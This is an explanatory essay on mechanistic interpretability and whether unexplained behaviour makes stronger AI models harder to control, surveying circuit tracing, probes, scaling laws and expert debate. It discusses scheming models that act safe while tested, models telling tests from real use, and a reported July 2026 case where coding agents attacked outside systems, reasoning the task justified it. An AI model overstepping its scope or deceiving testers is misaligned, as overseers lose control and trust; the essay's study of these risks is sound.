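# Why Explaining AI Behaviour Matters for Controlling More Powerful Models

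## What does it mean to explain an AI model's behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train a model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well on some measure. Nobody writes the finished program by hand, and its developers can seldom explain in detail how it reaches a particular answer. Interpretability is the attempt to find out, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

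Much of the research on explaining AI behaviour starts from a worry about control, the ability to predict what a model will do, correct it and stop it. Researchers disagree about how much control depends on explanation. To follow that disagreement, readers need to know where a model's behaviour comes from and what would count as explaining it.

### How training makes a model

A language model is a network of simple processing units, which researchers call neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. The connections between neurons vary in strength, and these strengths are the model's parameters, or weights. Text enters the network as numbers, and each layer of neurons transforms the numbers and passes them on. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with each input while the weights stay the same.

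Training sets the weights in two main stages. During pre-training, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next, works out how a small change in each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process on more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks or months, use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and cover billions or trillions of examples.

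A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a product through post-training. They train it further on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or programs grade them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly graded answers more likely. The grades may reflect what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and coding, can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers also train many recent models to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

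The developer picks the data, the layout of the network and the scoring rule, but no one chooses the mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The training algorithm settles on any weights that score well, whatever method those weights implement.

The method a model uses can be strange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People would solve such sums with simple carrying, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

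A model's developer can read all of its weights and activations, but no one can tell what several billion numbers do just by reading them.

### Three kinds of explanation

Someone who asks why a model did something may want any of three kinds of explanation. A behavioural explanation describes what the model does in which circumstances, for example that its safeguards tend to fail when a request is in a language rare in its training data. A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal steps that turned the input into the output. A training explanation identifies the documents, graded tasks or stage of training that gave the model the tendency.

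Having one of these explanations does not give us the others. Two models can behave identically on every test while computing their answers in quite different ways. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a behaviour back to training data ignore the model's internal computation.

An example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all three. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continued with "Austin".

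A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas answers "Austin". An experimenter can replace Dallas with Oakland (the answer should now be Sacramento), reword the question and try obscure towns to learn when the model gets capitals right. Such tests struggle to show how it gets them right. The model could produce "Austin" by identifying the state and then recalling its capital. It could also, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests as the alternative, have memorised the answer after seeing the same question in training.

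To find the mechanism, the team looked for features, which are patterns of activations that represent something recognisable, such as a place or an intention. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. The team therefore trained a substitute network, with 30 million features, to imitate the original. They then traced which features had strengthened which others on this one prompt.

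The result was a circuit, a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated features for producing the name of a capital. Together, these pushed the output towards "Austin". The model also used a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

But the circuit came from the substitute network, which is an imperfect copy, so the team tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it answered with something other than a capital. Then they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with the Oakland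 prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain by memorisation alone, because the prompt had not changed.

All of this concerns the finished model and leaves open how it came to connect Dallas with Texas. That would require a training explanation, which the team did not pursue. An investigator could search the training text for the sentence itself, which would bear directly on the memorisation theory, or estimate how the probability of "Austin" would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without certain documents and ask again, but this usually takes too much computing for large models. The estimates take less computing but are less reliable. Barez and colleagues list their problems as approximation errors that build up over a training run, chance differences between runs, and the amount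 of computing still needed for leading models.

Explaining a model's behaviour hardly matters when it is naming state capitals, but it matters more when the behaviour is dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a model that subverts human control. If developers could trace that behaviour to particular training examples, they could choose safer training data.

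### Probes, steering vectors and chains of thought

Anthropic estimated that circuit tracing takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. Much of the practical work uses simpler tools.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the fact that a text is about Texas. She runs many texts through the model, some about Texas and some not, records the activations at one layer, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. If the formula also works on new texts, the activations carry information that distinguishes the groups. This does not show that the model uses that information, or even that the information is about Texas. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes probes that distinguished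 types of reasoning with high accuracy, but did so by detecting the format of the tasks rather than real differences in the model's computation.

Where a probe reads, a steering vector writes. It is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations in order to change behaviour:

h' = h + av

Here h is the activation at some point in the model, in practice a long list of numbers. The direction v is a list of the same length, and the number a sets the strength. The rest of the network then computes with h' in place of h. For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0, 1), setting a = 3 gives h' = (2, 4), which strengthens whatever v stands for, while a = −1 gives h' = (2, 0), which removes it.

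The direction v can come from a probe, and adding it is then one way to test whether the model uses what the probe detects. If the behaviour changes as expected, the direction has some causal role, though it is harder to say how large. Researchers have found a single direction that makes a model more or less inclined to refuse requests, but Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that this direction is how the model represents refusal. It may be one of several representations.

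Reading a model's chain of thought or asking it to explain itself is simpler than studying its internal computation, and both can help. But a model's account of itself is also output, and it needs checking like any other output. When Anthropic researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had plausibly learned to explain addition from human explanations, but learned to do addition some other way.

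### When is an explanation good enough to rely on?

Plausible explanations of what happens inside a model are easy to produce. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) hold explanations to the ordinary standards of science: they should be falsifiable, reproducible, and able to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

If the model had kept answering "Austin" after the switch from Texas to California, that would have been strong evidence against the two-step account of the Dallas circuit. According to a joint review by researchers at five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, several groups rebuilt the method for small models with openly available weights and reproduced many of the original findings, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some of the components.

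These circuits are weakest at prediction. The same review describes them as "execution traces", records of what happened on one prompt. They can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without directly showing how it adds any two numbers, and how it got from Dallas to Austin without showing how it stores facts in general. This is a serious limitation if one accepts Sharkey and colleagues' definition, on which understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas one.

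An explanation of a model's behaviour should hold for new inputs, and an example from Lee and colleagues shows why. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it picks the masculine "el doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that drives this choice and is active for every doctor in her data. Suppose that all the doctors in her data are men and all the men are doctors. Then she can't tell from that data whether the neuron tracks doctors or men. If it tracks doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. If it tracks men, the neuron isn't evidence of that bias. To find out which it tracks, she needs sentences about doctors who aren't men or men who aren't doctors.

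This happens outside toy examples. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers studying chat conversations identified a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to carry over when they fed the same model ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues conclude that many current mechanistic explanations fall short because intervening on a feature often disturbs several behaviours, has different effects on similar inputs, or works no better than intervening on a different feature.

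According to the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026), Barez and colleagues also test how completely an explanation accounts for the behaviour and how easily people can understand it. Completeness is important. If the Dallas team had found only the shortcut to "Austin", their explanation would have been true but incomplete, and it would have misled people about what the model could do.

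### How much can researchers explain today?

The broadest expert assessment comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts help to prepare, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition (2025) found that developers "understand little about how their models operate internally". The second edition, from February 2026, still says that "Model outputs cannot yet be reliably explained". Bengio and colleagues write there that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Models spread information across so many neurons that it is hard to isolate the parts responsible for a behaviour. The techniques for isolating them need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly.

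Researchers have made progress since then, but in a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. They also call the belief that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

Bengio and colleagues note that in older industries where failure can kill, systems often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. By contrast, nobody can yet offer robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. This makes it harder to design oversight, set standards for safety tests, and decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

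## Why would unexplained behaviour make stronger models harder to control?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI models that nobody can fully explain, and most of the time the models behave well enough. The worry about control concerns what happens when developers give stronger models tasks and powers that no earlier model had. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Training produces mechanisms that nobody designed, and developers can explain few of them.
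2. A developer who doesn't know the mechanism has to predict a model's behaviour in new situations by extrapolating from its behaviour in old ones.
3. Stronger models meet more new situations, act with more autonomy, can hide more from the people testing them, and can do more damage.
4. So extrapolation becomes less reliable while its errors become more costly.
5. Control requires prediction, so stronger models will be harder to control unless developers learn to explain them.

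Suppose a model has handled ten thousand refund requests correctly. If its developer knows that it compares each receipt with the original order, she can work out what it will do with a new kind of receipt. Without knowing this, she has to guess whether the new receipt is similar enough to the earlier ones for the model to handle it correctly.

### Which steps rest on evidence?

Hardly anyone disputes that training produces mechanisms nobody designed, but in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. According to *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, researchers who work on the problem objected publicly. A partner at the firm, who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later admitted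 it wasn't true.

The claims about stronger models are partly observations and partly forecasts. Bengio and colleagues report that within a year, AI agents went from reliably completing coding tasks that take a programmer under ten minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour, and newer models have gone far beyond that. They also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Claims about how much damage a future model could do are forecasts.

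The claim that extrapolation will become less reliable is a judgement. Stronger models may also be more consistent and better at grasping what people want, and so make fewer mistakes even in unfamiliar situations. But if the chance of a serious failure fell from 1% to 0.1% while the harm from each failure grew a thousandfold, the expected harm would still be a hundred times greater. The claim that unpredictable models are harder to control is also a judgement, since a developer can sometimes stop a model that she can't predict.

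The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most careful version of the argument in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a model could go rogue and succeed. Developers can't safely test a model in such situations, because it could do exactly that during the test. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't carry over and people permanently lose control, developers can't try again.

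Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him, though Bob has never had the opportunity. Engineers also got the Moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. (They had designed their own spacecraft, of course, which is more than AI developers can say of a model's mechanism.)

He worries about five complications. Testers may fail to notice that a model is lying or cheating, and so reward it. They may recognise bad behaviour but be unable to train it away, as with jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They can't create some situations at all, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. The model may be working against them. Finally, they can't see how it thinks, which makes the other problems worse, because a developer who could follow a model's thinking could more easily catch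 a lie or notice a plot.

Safe tests also become scarcer as models improve, unless outside restrictions improve as quickly. A weak model is safe to test almost anywhere because it can't do much. A superintelligent model that was very good at hacking might be unsafe to run on most computer systems, and one that was very good at manipulation might be unsafe to talk to. Developers would then have less evidence about these models than about weaker ones, even though predicting their behaviour would matter more.

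### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that many of the risks of generative AI ultimately come from its opacity. He compares training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species and provides water, light and a trellis but doesn't choose the exact shape.

He traces several problems to this opacity. Developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that they didn't intend, so they struggle to rule it out. They also struggle to show others that the danger is real, because they can't catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought. They find jailbreaks only by trial and error, but seeing inside a model might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also keeps AI out of some useful work. For example, where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions,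 they can't use a model whose decisions nobody can explain.

Amodei accepts that developers can learn something by testing a model from outside, and Anthropic runs such tests. But he thinks they are unreliable for detecting deceit, a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems, then scan again to see whether the treatment is working, roughly as doctors do with a medical MRI. A model trained to produce clean scans might learn to do that without becoming any safer, so developers would have to keep the scan out of training. Amodei also wants them to avoid consulting it too often while they are still adjusting the same model.

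He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He also bet strongly that interpretability would reach the MRI stage within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. If AI arrived that early, interpretability would reach this stage three to nine years after the systems that need it. Anthropic set a more modest goal for 2027, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

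Amodei conceded that in April 2025 nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable.

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column for the news site Axios, reports that by September 2026 every leading laboratory had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing. Google DeepMind uses tools it calls a microscope to look for differences between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models for misalignment was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that no one fully understands the consequences of AI becoming so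 capable. VandeHei and Allen say, more bluntly than most researchers would, that the companies can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it.

Their example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, whose task was to solve a coding benchmark, instead targeted the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was outside its intended scope, but that the task was impossible, its peers were doing the same, and they should continue. The incident is good evidence that models now act with more autonomy and can do more damage. It is weaker evidence that such failures come from opacity, since investigators could read a stated motive in plain English. The investigators' difficulty was the amount of material, which forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

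### People have often used what they didn't understand

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, concludes that throughout history people have generally used things first and understood them later. Cheng gives the examples of James Watt, who improved the steam engine before anyone had a mature theory of heat; Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of filament materials without worrying about why any of them glowed; and farmers, who grew crops for thousands of years before molecular biology.

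This counts against Amodei's claim that the present lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he lists economies and human brain development among the many systems that people understand, and sometimes control, at the level of principles but not in detail.

The main reply is that trial and error works only when people can survive the errors. Edison could try another filament when one burned out, but nobody gets another try with Carlsmith's dangerous inputs. Carlsmith adds that advanced AI differs from most things scientists study, even nuclear reactors, because it may try to mislead them. In a further reply, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) compares AI developers who see no need for scientific theories with structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear.

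The objection is strong for most current uses of AI. If a chatbot gets a refund wrong, the company can apologise and fix the problem. The objection gets weaker as mistakes become harder to undo.

### People manage one another without reading brains

In Geneva in 2024, an interviewer asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI should stop releasing more powerful models because it doesn't understand the ones it has. According to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, an Inquirer.net report, Altman replied that nobody understands what happens in a human brain neuron by neuron either. People can still follow rules, and others can ask them to explain what they think.

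Carlsmith makes a stronger version of this point. Behaviour is the main evidence people have about one another, and developers can gather far more of it about a model than anyone can about a person. They can run a model through a huge variety of situations at computer speed, isolate the details that trigger a bad response, and watch how the pattern changes during training. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point of trusting a roughly human-level AI more than a person to turn down an option to take over the world.

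That may be a low bar, since we would trust few people with such an option. The important question is whether the AI is safe enough. Carlsmith agrees in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), arguing that a model's motives, taken together, have to produce safe behaviour only in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

Altman's comparison with people is weakest for deception. A scheming model, one that behaved well in order to gain power later, would try to act just like a safe one. If it did this well enough and knew enough about its situation, testers would struggle to tell the two apart by their behaviour, however many tests they ran. People deceive one another too, but a human liar has roughly the same abilities as the people checking on him. Behavioural evidence is therefore a good defence against accidental failures but a much poorer one against deliberate concealment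 by a model cleverer than its testers. How well the comparison holds depends on whether such models will exist.

### Complex systems may resist mechanistic explanation

Some critics agree that understanding AI models matters but think mechanistic interpretability studies them at too low a level. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for the online publication AI Frontiers, compare AI models to the weather and the mind. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron. In a complex system, many weak interactions produce behaviour that the parts don't show on their own, so scientists study patterns at a higher level.

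Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any explanation of an advanced model short enough to use must leave things out. The model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation they can keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same. They expect a short explanation to omit the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

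They also think attempts to explain models have a poor record. A DeepMind team spent months on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of neurons that seemed to carry out a particular task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those neurons did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. In March 2025, DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into a few features at a time. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

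Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, much as a steering vector does. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. They also observe that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that researchers can learn less from the individual parts than from how they are organised.

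Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field, is less pessimistic. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he suggests that reverse-engineering neural networks may be "merely very hard but not impossible". He guesses that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it. Potts adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

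Yudkowsky and Soares find the comparison with biology less reassuring. Biologists know far more about their subject than AI researchers know about theirs, even though AI researchers can read every number in a model and biologists can't see the position of every atom in a cell. Biology is older and better funded, but Yudkowsky and Soares also take the gap as a sign that AI is hard to interpret.

The argument from size is weaker than it seems, because programmers work on the Linux kernel without keeping all of it in mind. They understand it piece by piece and look up what they need. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a developer who wants to rule out a disaster needs to know about exactly those cases.

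*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from an online forum, takes the objection further by arguing that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the exact environment of interest. If so, control would be harder, because nobody can safely run a dangerous model in a dangerous situation. The author does expect that coarser models of an agent's behaviour could reliably predict what it would do in new situations, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott want. They disagree with Olah about which kind of explanation to look for, but a developer could side with either and still accept the argument for control.

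### The valuable capabilities may be the unreadable ones

Cheng goes further and argues that a complete explanation is impossible in principle. If people could fully explain a language model, a set of readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of program from the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that whatever makes language models better must be the part that readable rules can't describe.

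Cheng illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used. Ding cuts perfectly but can't write down how he does it. In Cheng's view, the obstacle is the form of if-then rules, not the length of the manual, because each quantity changes continuously with all the others.

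The proof has a gap. The failure of hand-written expert systems shows that specialists and engineers couldn't turn expertise into rules, not that no rules could match a language model. Rules extracted from a trained network might be far more numerous than those engineers wrote in the 1980s, and quite different in kind. People might be unable to read them all, but that would again be a problem of size rather than an impossibility.

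Cheng himself sees safety value in partial interpretability, which can narrow the most dangerous blind spots. He advises trusting a model's good intentions less and relying more on external limits, such as permissions that determine which systems it can reach. He points out that countries guard nuclear weapons with physical barriers and checks by several people, not just by educating the guards. This seriously challenges the argument that unexplained behaviour makes stronger models harder to control, because external limits offer control over models that nobody can explain.

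Outside limits can help whatever a model's motives are. But every permission a developer withholds makes the model less useful, and much of the appeal of a stronger model is that it can do more with less supervision. The limits also have to withstand the model's own attempts to get around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents targeted systems unrelated to their task.

### Could better understanding make things worse?

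The argument so far assumes that interpretability would at least do no harm. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubts that it does much good and suspects that it may do harm on balance. Segerie admits to deliberately overstating some claims to start a discussion.

Segerie thinks that for almost any safety goal, there is probably a better method than interpretability. Researchers have usually discovered a surprising behaviour by testing and only then looked inside the model for an explanation. If DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a model, he would expect ordinary prompting to have played a large part in the discovery.

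He also doubts that a list of a model's features would reveal whether it is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. And a model might seize power when it got the chance, without having planned to, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for finding itself in a jungle. Amodei's scan couldn't detect such a plan in advance because the model wouldn't have formed it yet.

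Segerie warns that studying how models work internally can do harm by helping developers make them more capable. Research on induction heads, small circuits that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, gave other researchers ideas for better model designs. He expects this to keep happening because developers can easily measure whether a model has become more capable but have no clear measure of whether it has become safer. He also warns of a false sense of control, since someone who has spent hours studying one circuit can easily feel that guarantees are close when they aren't.

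Potts cites the same work on induction heads as a success for interpretability, so the two agree about the facts but disagree about whether they are welcome. Potts also conceded in August 2025 that he could not name a clear safety success for the field. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible.

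If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. Segerie could fairly ask for stronger support for that prediction.

Nobody in this exchange measures how much interpretability speeds up capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025, about 0.1% as many people worked on interpretability as on making AI more capable. A field that small is unlikely to determine how fast capabilities advance, though a single good idea can matter more than the number of people behind it.

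Segerie also observes that atomic bombs are dangerous even though people fully understand how they work. Likewise, understanding a model wouldn't be enough to make it safe, but not understanding it could still make it harder to control.

### Does control require full understanding?

People who say that developers must understand AI to control it may mean that control requires full understanding, or they may be making the weaker claim that each gain in understanding improves control.

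Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the strong claim. Their standard for understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. Even they describe understanding as enormously helpful for alignment but "not a full solution".

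The strong claim is false as a general rule about control, since people control many things they only partly understand, including other people. It is more plausible for superintelligent models, where a single failure could be final. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that current approaches will produce highly reliable ways to check whether such systems are safe. He recommends combining several imperfect defences, with interpretability as one layer. A defender of the strong claim could accept all of this and still conclude that nobody should build superintelligence yet, because they and Nanda disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

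The weak claim has wider support. Amodei says each advance in interpretability makes developers better at looking inside models and diagnosing their problems, so it is not all-or-nothing. Carlsmith thinks even limited transparency can bring important safety benefits. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained why his team had stopped pursuing complete understanding in favour of methods it can test on today's models. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he finds simple, boring and effective.

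Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and a probe catches half of the models they miss. Developers who used both would miss one in twenty. But if the probe misses the same models as the tests, adding it doesn't help. And if the probe makes developers feel safe enough to cut back on tests, they may end up with less control than before. The weak claim therefore holds only if the new understanding catches failures that other checks miss, and developers don't treat it as a reason to drop those checks.

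## Can developers predict what training will produce?

Insurers can predict how many of their customers will die in a year without knowing what will kill any one of them. AI developers might likewise find regularities in training that let them predict how a model will behave, even if they can't explain why. If those predictions were good enough, the argument that unexplained models are hard to control would be much weaker.

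### Scaling laws predict average error

Developers already forecast one thing very well, which is how accurately a model will predict text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their error fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew:

L = aC^−b

Here L is the loss, the model's average prediction error, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. C is the computing power used in training. Researchers find the constants a and b by fitting the curve to small training runs.

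Kaplan and colleagues found that b was about 0.05. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. Later versions of the formula add a constant for the error that no model could remove, since nobody can always guess the next word.

According to its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI used such a curve to predict GPT-4's final loss soon after training began, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was accurate, and making it did not require knowing how GPT-4 works internally.

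But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model can gain an important ability without changing the average much. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that guesses blindly among a thousand answers has a loss of about 6.9 on those tokens, and a model that always gets them right has a loss of zero. Learning to add would therefore lower the average loss by about 0.000007, which is too small to see on the loss curve.

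OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes how the company successfully forecast the model's performance on a set of programming problems. It also describes a test that asks whether a bet that turned out badly was still wise, on which OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 got nearly everything right, although that trend suggested it would do even worse than they had.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

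Jason Wei and colleagues made surprises like this famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They collected dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did much better. GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

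Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness mostly came from the scoring. A test scored only on exact answers gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, small models did slightly better than chance. They also deliberately made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-recognition networks, just by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

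Some arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the model has the same chance p of getting each one right. It completes the task with probability p^20:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while success on the whole task rises about seventyfold. Someone who tested only whole tasks would see a useless model become a good one. By the same arithmetic, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and raising accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps.

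This explains how smooth progress can look like a jump. The jump still matters, because both ordinary users and criminals want the whole task done. Developers can use this explanation to forecast only if they know which steps a task involves and can measure weaker models' accuracy on each one. Real steps also aren't independent. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes will do better than the table's figures, and one that builds on an early mistake may do worse.

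Researchers have since spent less time on whether emergence is real and more on which abilities they can forecast. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller model size. This sometimes let them predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That range is useful, but far short of the ten-thousandfold range over which OpenAI predicted loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time.

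In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a reinforcement learning run. They used it to predict how the model would score later in the run on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. The run took 100,000 hours of chip time. Such predictions help a developer decide whether to keep paying for training, but they give little information about what else the model is learning.

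### Forecasters expected too little

Forecasts for the whole field are a harder test, because the forecasters had to predict what developers would try as well as how well it would work. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
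| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
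| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario *AI 2027* described, though many people thought it wildly aggressive.

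The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. Their median estimate was about 28 years too late. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

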